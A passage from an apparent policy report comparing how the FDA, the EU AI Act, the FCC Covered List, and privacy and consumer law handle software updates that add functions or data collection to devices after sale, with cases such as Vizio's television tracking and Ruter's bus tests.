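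Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence* lists a newer hearing app, from the company Tuned, with a date of 26 September 2025. Tuned's evidence included two weeks of everyday use, after which users completed the same questionnaire as in Apple's study. Tuned compared their scores with those for self-fitted and professionally fitted reference versions. The case suggests that later reviews can reuse a measure the FDA already knows, though it is much less thoroughly documented than Apple's.

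### What a plan for the earbuds would have to say

The FDA reviewed Apple's finished software and the study results before authorizing the function. With a change plan, it would have had to judge software that didn't exist yet from a description and a test Apple promised to run.

Apple could not have used a change plan for this update. In 2022 the earbuds weren't a medical device, so Apple had no application to attach a plan to. Even if it had, a plan can cover only changes within the device's intended use, and helping people with hearing loss is a different use from playing music.

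A plan becomes possible once the hearing aid itself has authorization. Suppose Apple wanted to update the software every year to improve how it amplifies speech. The description of modifications would have to specify which part of the amplification would change and the maximum loudness, for the same adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. "Better sound" would be far too vague. The protocol might require a new comparison with the version that the FDA authorized, using the same questionnaire and the 3-point margin. It would also need to include measurements in the ear canal, since a questionnaire could miss sound that is pleasant but too loud. If the new version failed any of these tests, the protocol would have to block its release. The impact assessment would consider, for example, whether stronger amplification combined badly with a planned change to noise cancellation.

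This plan would not cover a version for children or for people with severe hearing loss. It also would not cover using the earbuds' microphones to detect coughing, even if the code were a small addition to the same update.

### The EU AI Act's rule on pre-determined changes

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for selecting job applicants and some safety components of products. Under Article 43(4), a provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after its release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe in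 detail these changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

The AI Act is clearer than the Cyber Resilience Act about products already in use. It requires the new assessment whether the provider intends to distribute the modified system further or the current user keeps using it.

The Act is less clear on whether a provider can plan a change of purpose in advance. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose. Read literally, this definition could exempt a new purpose that the provider had planned. But the Act's preamble says that a system whose intended purpose changes should count as new. That reading is more sensible and matches the FDA's limit.

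None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Most household devices will probably stay outside the high-risk category. A doorbell camera that recognises visitors might fall within it, because the list includes systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement.

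### How specific the plan must be

A plan that is too broad lets the maker change almost anything, while one that is too narrow saves little work, because updates seldom turn out exactly as the company imagined them years earlier. The FDA leans towards narrow plans. In its draft guidance for all devices, it warns against "a list of any/all modifications that a manufacturer may possibly make" and asks for only a few that the maker can test, the law firm King & Spalding reports in *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The Cyber Resilience Act's exception for functions the maker foresaw has the weakness of encouraging makers to list every conceivable function, and the FDA's approach removes much of that incentive. A maker also can't easily widen a plan later, because changing it usually requires a new application.

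Suppose that a regulator did review smart bulbs, and that a maker sold one from the start as a lamp that also detects movement. Its plan might allow new detection code if the bulb:

- noticed a person in its own room in at least 95 of 100 trials
- reacted to a person in the flat next door in no more than 1 of 100
- kept its record of movements for a day at most and sent it to nobody.

The numbers are invented, but a laboratory could check each one. A plan to "improve sensing and related services" would give the laboratory nothing to check and might let the maker start measuring how people breathe in their sleep.

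Approving a plan in advance works best for updates that improve an existing function, but most of the updates that surprised owners in the cases above added a new one. Under the FDA's terms, no plan could have covered Vizio's tracking software, because measuring audiences is not part of a television's intended use. Vizio would have had to apply again, and the plan would have been useful mainly as a record of what the authority had not approved.

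### Who checks that an update stayed inside the plan

Under the FDA's system, the maker checks the updated product. It decides whether an update fits the plan, runs the tests, and keeps the results that it would otherwise have submitted. The maker has to send the FDA a summary of the changes only if it later applies for something that the plan doesn't cover, and even then the FDA "does not intend to re-review the adequacy" of changes that followed the plan.

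Carmakers have a similar power under UN Regulation 156, since they decide which updates the authority needs to hear about. A change plan has the advantage that the maker and the regulator agree on the test and the pass mark beforehand. Someone still has to inspect the file, but they only need to check whether the update met the criteria, not debate whether the change was important. A maker that releases an update that fails the test has departed from the plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can go to court to have the product seized or its distribution stopped.

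Publishing the plan would let more people check. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must reach, without disclosing trade secrets. It also recommends that the product's labelling say it has an authorized plan. Such disclosure would have helped the buyer of the hypothetical bulb whose maker planned radio sensing before the sale but recorded it only in a file for the authorities. But a buyer may have to look for the details, because IMDRF advises makers to leave changes they haven't made yet out of the labelling. This avoids confusion about what a device can currently do, which matters when a nurse is using it, but a person choosing a lamp might care more about the planned changes.

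### Products that no regulator reviews at the outset

A plan needs someone to approve it. The FDA accepts plans only in applications on which it makes an affirmative decision. By that standard, a lamp, speaker or television can't have a change plan in most of the world, because its maker declares that it complies and no authority makes a decision. IMDRF mentions that some countries let makers of medical devices certify themselves, but says only that those makers must ensure their plans are compatible with self-certification.

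EU law allows planned changes without outside approval. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the directly listed high-risk systems assess their own products, as most makers do under the Cyber Resilience Act. Their plans are therefore less persuasive than those the FDA reviews, because no outside body could have rejected them.

Extending the FDA's model to household devices would require a body to review them before sale, with staff who understood sensing and data collection as well as electrical safety. Reviews could be slow. The FDA took 283 days to review one function for one family of earbuds, though a medical claim needs clinical evidence and a review of a lamp's data flows doesn't. A regulator could reduce the work by reviewing plans only for products that can hear, see or otherwise detect people. The hypothetical bulb would need review because its circuit board has a microphone, but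 its maker sells it as a lamp and might not think to apply.

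## The view that untrusted suppliers should be kept out

A change plan works only if the maker follows it. Some governments won't rely on that when a rival state could put the maker under pressure. They argue that whoever signs the updates can make a harmless device harmful overnight. Inspecting the version on sale, they say, gives little assurance about later ones, so the authority should judge the supplier.

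### The case for judging the supplier

A laboratory that takes a robot vacuum apart and finds nothing wrong has checked only one unit running one version of its software. The maker, or a government with power over the maker, could later send code that makes the robot's camera record a particular home, and the laboratory would have had no way to find that code before it was sent. The Body Problem's *Designed In*, a newsletter essay that calls for restrictions on foreign home robots, starts from the same point, that every connected device receives its software from someone else.

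Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* that testing one device's hardware doesn't show that the next is safe, because someone could take a single unit off the production line and fit it with a modified chip. Krell thinks software is easier to check because a backdoor exists in every copy. But that is true only if every device gets the same file, and an update server can offer one version to a tester and another to a chosen household, so testing a sample of the software has the same problem.

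### How the Covered List works

The main US tool is the Covered List, which the FCC maintains under a 2019 law. It lists communications equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the agency can't add anything on its own initiative and must implement the determinations of national security authorities.

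Equipment on the list can't receive a new FCC authorization, so new models can't enter the US market. Listing doesn't affect devices people already own, and shops can still import and sell models the FCC has already authorized. It also blocks later changes to those models, although the FCC has temporarily waived this for some software updates.

### From named companies to whole categories

The first entries on the FCC's Covered List, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies, including the network equipment maker Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. The FCC added the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky a year later. These entries apply the view directly, because the agencies identified the suppliers they distrusted. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole types of product made abroad. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, examines this shift.

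| Product | Added | What counts as foreign | Who can grant an exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones and their critical components | December 2025 | Production in a foreign country, at first without a definition | Department of War or Homeland Security |
| Home routers | March 2026 | Any major stage of production abroad, including design and development | Department of War or Homeland Security |
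| Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid | July 2026 | Failing a test of US manufacture and component cost | Department of War or Homeland Security |
| Mobile robots | July 2026 | Failing the same test | Department of War |

The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The producer's nationality makes no difference in any of the four categories, so a router from Germany needs an exemption just as one from China does.

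According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the robot entry includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers that weigh more than 4.4 pounds with their dock and have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. Lamps, televisions and speakers are in none of the four categories, so the hypothetical bulb could come from almost any company in the world.

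The definition of a foreign robot fits the argument about updates poorly because it ignores who designs the robot and who writes its software. The law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as domestic if it is manufactured in the US and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A robot that meets this test is domestic even if a company in Shenzhen writes its firmware and holds the signing key. A robot from an American company that writes all its own code could be foreign if most of its motors came from Japan.

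In August 2026 the Department of War removed inverters that can't feed power into the public grid from the entry for inverters, because a failure in one would have only local effects. It also decided to treat inverters as domestic if they qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, which is unavailable for products made with material help from "prohibited foreign entities" (FCC, 2026). Applying this rule at least involves a judgement about suppliers, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the software.

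### Updates in the national security determinations

Each of these categories is based on a determination by a group of agencies that the White House convened. In the determination on inverters, quoted by the FCC (2026), the agencies warn that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters or use them to collect and exfiltrate data". In the determination on robots, they warn that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or could take control of the robots remotely.

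Updates play a smaller part in the router determination than the argument would suggest. The determination, which the FCC (2026) published in full, deals mostly with hackers who exploit vulnerabilities and with dependence on foreign factories. It mentions updates only in an annex, where applicants for an exemption are asked who is responsible for them.

The agencies came closer in the robot determination. In a passage quoted by ClearanceJobs (2026), they write that US users can see little of a foreign robot's development and software, which increases the risk that "updates are withheld, or functionality is altered in ways that degrade the device". A Hacker News commenter quotes another line, about "dependencies on unsecure over the air updates". The agencies were apparently thinking more about a robot malfunctioning or being hijacked by an outsider than about its maker adding a new way to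 listen.

K&L Gates lists three incidents that the agencies cite as evidence:

- In early 2026 a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps of people's homes.
- In September 2025 an exploit let an attacker take over a robot and look for others nearby.
- In April 2025 a report identified what may have been a pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots, with access to the camera and full control.

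The first two are security flaws that any careless maker could have left in its product. Only the third suggests that a supplier may have built in access for itself, and that access was there from the start. In none of them did a maker use an update against the owners. This doesn't refute the view, which is about what a supplier could do in a crisis. But the case for it rests on capability and motive, with little record of suppliers actually using updates this way.

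Inverters are a similar case. After Reuters reported that undocumented communication devices had turned up in Chinese solar equipment, US authorities found no definitive evidence of hidden devices in the inverters, according to pv magazine USA (2026). The Department of Energy still recommended detailed firmware analysis and the use of US-based companies for operation and maintenance. Supporters of exclusion can accept this result, since an inverter with an ordinary internet connection doesn't need a hidden one. On that reasoning, however, no clean inspection could count against their view, even though they would treat any suspicious one as evidence for it.

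### Conditional approvals

A producer can ask for a conditional approval, which exempts a product or a class of products from the list. The application for routers has three parts:

1. **The company.** The applicant names everyone who holds 5% or more of the equity, gives the nationality and residence of directors and executives, and discloses any foreign government ownership, financing or influence.
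2. **The product.** It provides a detailed list of parts with their countries of origin. It also states where the firmware comes from and which entities own the intellectual property and are responsible for software updates.
3. **US manufacturing.** It submits a plan with deadlines for making the product in the US, and reports on progress every quarter.

The question about updates is the right one to ask under this view, because the answer identifies who will be able to change the device. But unless the departments request more information, the applicant doesn't have to submit the firmware, security test results or a description of planned updates. An officer of the company must promise to disclose material changes to the answers. The company would presumably have to report moving its update team to another country, but not releasing firmware that switched on a microphone, because that wouldn't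 change any answer on the form.

The third part has little to do with updates, because building a new factory in the United States doesn't change who signs the software. Router approvals last up to 18 months, which gives the company time to move production. Robot makers, who must apply by 1 January 2028, also have to state how many people they'll hire and how much factory space they'll add, in square feet.

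Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, counted 17 approvals exempting routers from the list. The Taiwanese company Asus later won one for its entire consumer router range, according to Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up*. Krell told ClearanceJobs in July that no Chinese manufacturer of drones or routers had received one. The list's categories do not formally single out any nationality, but the exemptions seem to restore the old distinction between trusted and distrusted suppliers.

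### The connected-vehicle rule

A US Commerce Department rule fits this view more closely. It prohibits certain software and connectivity hardware linked to China or Russia in cars that exchange data with the outside world. Sidley reports that the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The FCC's robot listing, by contrast, took effect immediately.

Under this rule, the origin of the code matters even if the car comes from an American factory. *Designed In* recommends the rule as a template for robots because it restricts only the components that connect the device, not the whole device. The rule is also easier to defend than a ban on all foreign products, since it doesn't treat a Swedish software supplier like a Chinese one. It does not address what a supplier that passes the test may put in an update.

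### Ruter's bus tests

A buyer can also examine the supplier's access directly. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in isolation inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras weren't connected to the internet, so there was no risk of the buses transmitting images. It also reports that Yutong had digital access to the control systems of its bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could in theory have used this access to affect the bus. According to a statement in Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*, the supplier could have stopped the bus or made it inoperable. About 850 Yutong buses were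 running in Norway, according to EVMagz.

Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not vehicle control (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). This assurance about how Yutong uses its access doesn't settle Ruter's question of what the access would allow.

The tests don't show that Chinese buses are more dangerous than European ones. The Chinese bus was new and the Dutch one was three years old, so any difference between them could be due to age rather than origin. The statement in Sustainable Bus attributes the risk to over-the-air updates, which other new buses also have, rather than to the bus's origin. Fortune (2025) reports that Ruter announced stricter security requirements. Because the bus's critical systems are only loosely integrated, an operator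 can cut the bus off from outside contact and monitor updates before they take effect.

This is a real alternative to exclusion, but only for a customer with engineers, a fleet worth protecting and some bargaining power. The owner of a robot vacuum usually has none of these, and the app may stop working if the owner disconnects the vacuum from the internet.

### Whether origin is a good guide

One objection is that a product's country of origin doesn't show what an update does. Matt Wyckhouse, whose company Finite State analyses firmware, told IMPO that "Security is a property of engineering, not geography". He supports the listings but wants the government to assess the devices as well. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security regards the bans as arbitrary and says they can feel like protectionism, since every connected technology has vulnerabilities. Among supporters, the Foundation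 for American Innovation presents the robot listing mainly as a security measure but also welcomes it as industrial policy.

Domestic makers have also added data collection or prepared to do so. Vizio and Meta, the companies behind the television tracking and the NameTag code, are both American, so a strict ban on foreign suppliers would not have affected their updates.

The best reply is that some companies are easier to hold accountable than others. The FTC could sue Vizio for tracking its customers and make it pay. That would be much harder with a company whose staff, servers and money are in China, especially if it had acted on its government's orders. This is a good reason to treat some suppliers differently when the danger is espionage or sabotage, but a poor one for excluding a German company with offices and assets in the US. Keeping out untrusted suppliers also does nothing about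 ordinary commercial data collection, which most households are more likely to encounter.

In July 2026 the FCC also adopted a ban on new devices with certain components from companies on the list, and proposed that makers disclose what hardware and software their products contain. Wyckhouse calls the proposal encouraging. A list of software components could reveal code from a distrusted supplier, but not what a trusted supplier does with its own code.

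### Devices that stay in use

Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock objects that the FCC "drew a line at the import stage", although devices already in American networks have the same update channels and remote access as the ones it now keeps out. Routers are a clear example, because according to the government's own determination, most routers in American homes and businesses come from abroad.

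Supporters can answer that a ban at least stops the number from growing, and the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US has acted before foreign robots become as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment did. This is convincing for humanoid robots, which few people own, but less so for robot vacuums. The five largest makers of cleaning robots are all Chinese, according to 2025 figures cited by Deseret News (2026). Shops can still sell their older models, and someone who buys one next year will get updates from a company the listing was meant to keep out.

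The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FCC proposed going further, by stopping imports and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already authorized. Even then, people could keep using the drones they own, and the same companies would still write the drones' software.

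## The view that privacy and consumer law should do the checking

A ban on distrusted suppliers leaves every other maker free to release an update that collects more data. Another view is that privacy and consumer law should handle this problem, since it already limits what companies may collect and forbids them to mislead customers. Product approval would cover shocks, fires and radio interference, while courts and data protection authorities would deal with the data.

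### The case for regulating use

The harm from a new function depends largely on what the company does with the data. Vizio could have used the same screen-matching software to suggest programmes to people who had asked for suggestions. A laboratory examining the television would have found much the same code either way, because the difference lay in Vizio's contracts with its clients. Similarly, inspecting the hypothetical bulb would not reveal a server program that works out when the household sleeps.

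Privacy law covers the firmware, the app and the server. It applies to devices of any age, so nobody has to decide whether an update is a substantial modification or places an old device on the market a second time. Makers can also release security fixes without waiting for approval.

Consumer protection lawyers also have more relevant expertise. They have been judging advertisements for decades, whereas an engineer who measures radio emissions has no particular skill in judging whether a pop-up is honest.

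### Deception and unfairness in the Vizio case

The US has no general federal privacy law for consumer devices, so the FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury.
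2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC accused Vizio of both deception and unfairness. It brought two counts of deception, one because the "Smart Interactivity" setting hid the tracking and the other because Vizio never provided the programme suggestions it had promised. It also called the tracking itself unfair, because Vizio collected and shared sensitive viewing data without consent, through a medium that people would not expect to track them.

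The unfairness count matters most for later updates. A company can avoid a charge of deception by describing its tracking honestly, perhaps on a page that few people read. If tracking without consent is unfair in itself, the company has to ask for permission. But that theory is contestable, and the settlement left open what counts as substantial injury when the harm concerns information. Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chairman at the time, supported the settlement but wrote separately that the agency needed to examine that question more rigorously.

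The settlement required Vizio to prominently disclose that it collected viewing data and to get express consent before collecting or sharing it. Vizio also had to delete most of the data it had collected and set up a privacy programme to evaluate its own practices and its partners. According to the FTC, Vizio paid $2.2 million, of which $1.5 million went to the agency and the rest to New Jersey. The total was about 20 cents for each of the 11 million connected televisions it had sold since 2010. The owners received none of it. An FTC employee wrote in the comments below the announcement that individual refunds would have been too small to justify printing and posting the cheques, so the federal share went to the US Treasury.

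Vizio later paid $17 million to settle a private class action over the same tracking, which covered about 16 million televisions. The settlement raised Vizio's cost to a little over a dollar per set, before lawyers' fees.

The FTC would now find it harder to get even the 20 cents. It sued Vizio under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not let the agency recover money. The FTC can still ask a court to stop a practice, and it can seek civil penalties from a company that violates an existing order. But for a first offence, state laws are often more powerful.

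### The state suits against television makers

On 15 December 2025 Texas sued the television makers Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over ACR, the kind of tracking software that Vizio had installed. The state claimed that the companies were recording what people watched without consent and selling the information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025) reports that a judge refused a temporary restraining order against LG, and that the state dropped its claims against the company four days later. Texas won an order against Samsung on 5 January 2026, but the court withdrew it the next day, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit*.

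Both companies settled anyway. Samsung agreed to make its disclosures and consent screens clearer but did not have to give up ACR (FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*). It denies breaking any law and maintains that its televisions "do not spy on consumers". LG accepted an agreed judgment in May 2026 and must obtain consent when it makes the disclosure or immediately afterwards (Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit*, 2026).

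How much choice LG's customers gained is less clear than the state's announcement suggests. Texas Border Business' *Texas Families Gain Control Over TV Privacy Following Paxton’s Agreement with LG* describes both a promise not to collect viewing data without informed consent and "a clear and simple way to opt out". A viewer who ignores the pop-up shares no viewing data under an opt-in system but does share it under an opt-out. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) treats the opt-out as the main change. Neither account mentions a payment.

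LG will deliver its new notice by updating its televisions, and TechSpot reports that Samsung will deliver its consent screens the same way. An advantage of the legal route is that a court can order a company to use updates to fix problems it caused through updates, including on televisions already in people's homes.

The suits against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still open when LG settled. On 25 November 2026 Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, also sued TCL. According to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026), the state alleges that TCL's sets capture sound and picture data every 500 milliseconds, even from a laptop that uses the television as a monitor. It also alleges that the sets store data while offline and send it once they reconnect, so disconnecting a set temporarily would only delay the transfer. Nebraska is asking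 for civil penalties, and no court has tested the allegations.

Private suits have had mixed results. A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims from a proposed class action against Sony over viewing data because the plaintiffs had not pleaded them adequately. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reports that two common-law claims survived. Wiretap laws date from a time when eavesdroppers were usually outsiders, and they are awkward to apply when the television's own maker collects the data.

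### Consent and new purposes in Europe

European law sets two limits on new data collection. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent to store information on a person's device or read information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what the company does with personal data, wherever it came from.

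The consent rule applies equally to new devices and those already in use. If an update adds automatic content recognition (ACR) to a television for advertising, the maker must ask for consent before the tracking starts. Read literally, the rule also covers installing firmware, since that stores information on the device. A security update would probably be exempt as strictly necessary, but code used only to measure audiences for advertisers would not.

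The GDPR also restricts new uses of old data. A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. If it wants a new purpose without asking for consent, Article 6(4) gives it five factors to consider. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical bulb wants to reuse its on/off messages, which it receives for remote control, to work out when people sleep, either for a report to the owner or for sale to advertisers:

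| Factor | Sleep report for the owner | Sale to advertisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the original purpose | Weak, though it is part of the same app | None |
| Context of collection | The owner may be surprised but sees the result | Nobody expects a lamp to inform advertisers |
| Nature of the data | Sleeping hours, which may hint at health problems | The same |
| Consequences | One member of a household could monitor another | Profiling by companies the household has never dealt with |
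| Safeguards | The maker could do the analysis on the phone | Encryption does not protect against the buyer |

The sale clearly fails this test. The sleep report may or may not pass, so a careful maker would leave it off until the owner asked for it. In either case, the company has to tell people about the new purpose before it begins. The test works even though the bulb, its firmware and its certification papers have not changed.

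The GDPR also requires a company to assess the effects of data processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The company must do this before the processing starts and review the assessment when the risk changes. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority has eight weeks to respond, or up to fourteen in complex cases. But the company decides whether the risk is high enough to require these steps, so a maker that underestimates the risk of a new function can skip them, much as it can misclassify an update under the Cyber Resilience Act.

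### The UK guidance on smart devices

The UK has kept its own versions of both laws. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its final guidance for smart devices, *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026), on 11 June 2026. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) presents the guidance as giving companies certainty about how to ask for informed consent, explain their use of data and let people exercise their rights.

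The ICO's draft *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2025) includes a worked example of automatic content recognition (ACR) that is the opposite of Vizio's update on almost every point. A television company wants to identify what people watch so that it can personalise advertisements. It leaves ACR off by default, briefly explains the technology during set-up, and makes the accept and refuse buttons equally prominent. Users can change their choice later in the settings.

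The draft also rejects the argument that a cheap television needs advertising income to exist. A company may consider that income necessary for its business, but it still has to ask for consent, because "on a technical level, you can provide the service without any advertising".

If a light bulb, for example, has no internet connection of its own and connects to a phone over Bluetooth, the consent rule does not cover the transmission between them. The rule applies as soon as the maker stores or reads the bulb's information in the app. By the same reasoning, the rule would not cover signals between a Philips Hue lamp and its hub, but it would cover data that the maker reads from the hub.

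Timing is the main issue for updates, and the final guidance treats when to give people privacy information as a separate topic. The underlying law requires prior consent and prior notice of new purposes. A television that gains ACR two years after purchase needs its owner's consent at that point, because the answers given at set-up concerned a product that did not yet track anyone. A general clause about "future improvements" in the original terms would not be enough, because valid consent has to be specific and informed.

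### EU consumer law on changes after purchase

Privacy law covers personal data, but an update can also remove a function, slow a device down or fill its screen with advertisements. EU consumer law has separate rules for such changes, and the strictest apply more to services than to devices.

Directive (EU) 2019/770 covers digital content and digital services such as streaming subscriptions. Under Article 19, a trader that supplies a service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if:

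- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the trader explains the change clearly.

If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must also give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer can usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The trader can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the unchanged version.

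Article 19 mostly does not apply to firmware, though it would be a good rule for it. Software that comes with a product and is needed for its functions is part of the sales contract, which falls under Directive (EU) 2019/771 on the sale of goods. That directive requires the seller to supply the updates needed to keep the product as promised, including security updates, but has no counterpart to Article 19. Its duties also fall on the shop, which usually cannot write or refuse an update. The monthly subscription for movement alerts from Hue lamps is probably a digital service covered by Article 19, but the firmware in the lamps probably is not.

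Directive (EU) 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, deals with updates more directly. It adds several practices to the EU's blacklist of commercial practices that are always unfair, so an authority does not have to prove that a listed practice influenced consumers. One addition bans withholding the fact that an update "will negatively impact the functioning of goods with digital elements" or the use of digital content or services. Another bans "presenting a software update as necessary when it only enhances functionality features".

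The ban on withholding information targets updates that make a product work worse, including security updates. The preamble gives the example of a new phone operating system that affects the battery or slows the phone down. A television that starts reporting what its owner watches works as well as before, so its maker could plausibly argue that it has nothing to disclose under this ban.

The ban on false necessity comes closer to the problem, because a maker that wants its new tracking on as many devices as possible has a motive to call the update essential. But the ban leaves a large gap because it covers updates that "only" enhance features. If the maker packages the tracking software with one genuine security fix, the update does more than that, and the claim that it is necessary is arguably true. Single-block firmware makes such bundling common even among makers that don't intend to exploit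 the gap.

The older general rules on misleading omissions still apply, including after a sale. An authority could use them against an update like Vizio's, but it would have to show that the missing information mattered to consumers' decisions.

### Late enforcement and small penalties

The main weakness of this view, and the best argument for prior approval, is that authorities usually act after a company has taken the data. In Vizio's case, they acted three years after. The FTC's account of the settlement does not mention the copies of the data that Vizio's clients already had, and one reader asked about them below the announcement.

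A violation can also be profitable if the penalty is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a maker earned $1 per television per year from viewing data. Over three years it would take in $3 per set and then pay a 20-cent penalty, so it would profit from breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught. Nebraska alleges that income from data lets TCL undercut its competitors' prices. If so, honest makers lose sales until the authorities act.

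Supporters of the legal route can point to much larger fines and settlements since then. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had collected people's face data without consent. In 2025 France's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million over cookies, under the same consent rule that applies to televisions. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Roku settled with Florida over children's data by agreeing to spend an estimated $25 million on parental controls and privacy protections, according to Law360's *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit*.

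Deletion orders have become stricter too. In a 2023 case about employees' access to customers' videos, the FTC required Ring to delete videos as well as the models and algorithms it had derived from them. Such an order removes some of the lasting benefit of breaking the law, which a fine alone may not do. It would be less effective against a company like Vizio, which sold the data itself to clients who had already used it.

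Strong laws can also deter a company before it releases anything. When Ring introduced face recognition in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict the technology. No official had to inspect the update. This is probably the best evidence for the view, although it comes from specific rules with serious penalties, and general rules against deception did not deter Vizio.

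Enforcement also needs an authority with time and staff. In *Think your smart toaster is just making toast* (2026), the UK's data regulator, the ICO, promised to check that year whether makers of connected televisions comply with the law. Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which? welcomed this but warned that "guidance on its own isn't enough". Days later, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints. Private groups can take on some of the enforcement. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reports that in Portugal, the association Citizens Voice has asked the courts to examine data collection by LG televisions and wants some models taken off sale. LG denies the underlying allegations.

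### Bystanders and people who refuse

An owner's consent does not cover guests, children or neighbours, but the law gives them some protection. Under the ICO's draft, data protection law does not apply to an owner who lets visitors use a smart speaker, because this is a household activity, but it applies fully to the speaker's maker when the maker uses the visitors' data for its own purposes. The ICO also considers a voice to be specially protected biometric data when the device compares it with stored voice profiles, even if the person speaking never created a profile. The same reasoning would apply to a stranger whose face a doorbell compares with those of the owner's friends. The stranger cannot consent through the owner's app, so the maker would struggle to show a valid legal basis for the comparison.

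Radio sensing is harder to fit under these laws. The neighbour isn't a user of the lamps, so the rule on reading data from devices gives that person no say. The GDPR applies only if the information relates to an identifiable person. A record such as "movement at 3 a.m., somewhere near lamp 4" may qualify, depending on whether the maker could work out who lives next door. If the lamps react to movement and send nothing to the maker, it is hard to say that any company is using the neighbour's data.

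Owners who refuse face a different difficulty, because one package may contain both the new function and a fix they need. Under the directive on the sale of goods, a buyer who was properly informed but fails to install a necessary update within a reasonable time loses the right to complain about faults caused solely by its absence. Data protection law separates the two decisions. Because consent must be free, a maker can install the package but must leave the tracking off until the owner agrees, and it may not withhold the fix from owners who refuse. This prevents unwanted data collection if the maker obeys, but it doesn't help an owner who objects to having dormant tracking code on the device at all.

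Refusing also helps only if the device respects the choice. *The Verge* reported tests by Northeastern University in which televisions from Samsung, Roku and Vizio still sent traffic consistent with ACR after the researchers had opted out. One of the three brands had promised the FTC nearly ten years earlier that it would track only people who agreed. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), by a Taiwanese online community called anoni.net, notes that the traffic was encrypted, so nobody could confirm what it contained. It may have been harmless, but an owner who switches the setting off still cannot verify that the tracking has stopped.

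## The view that outsiders should test devices after updates

Some researchers, consumer groups and authorities argue that outsiders can measure what a device does, and repeat the measurement after an update, instead of relying on the maker's settings or technical file. Without such tests, an owner who opts out of tracking has to trust that the setting works, and an authority that reads the technical file has to trust that it is accurate.

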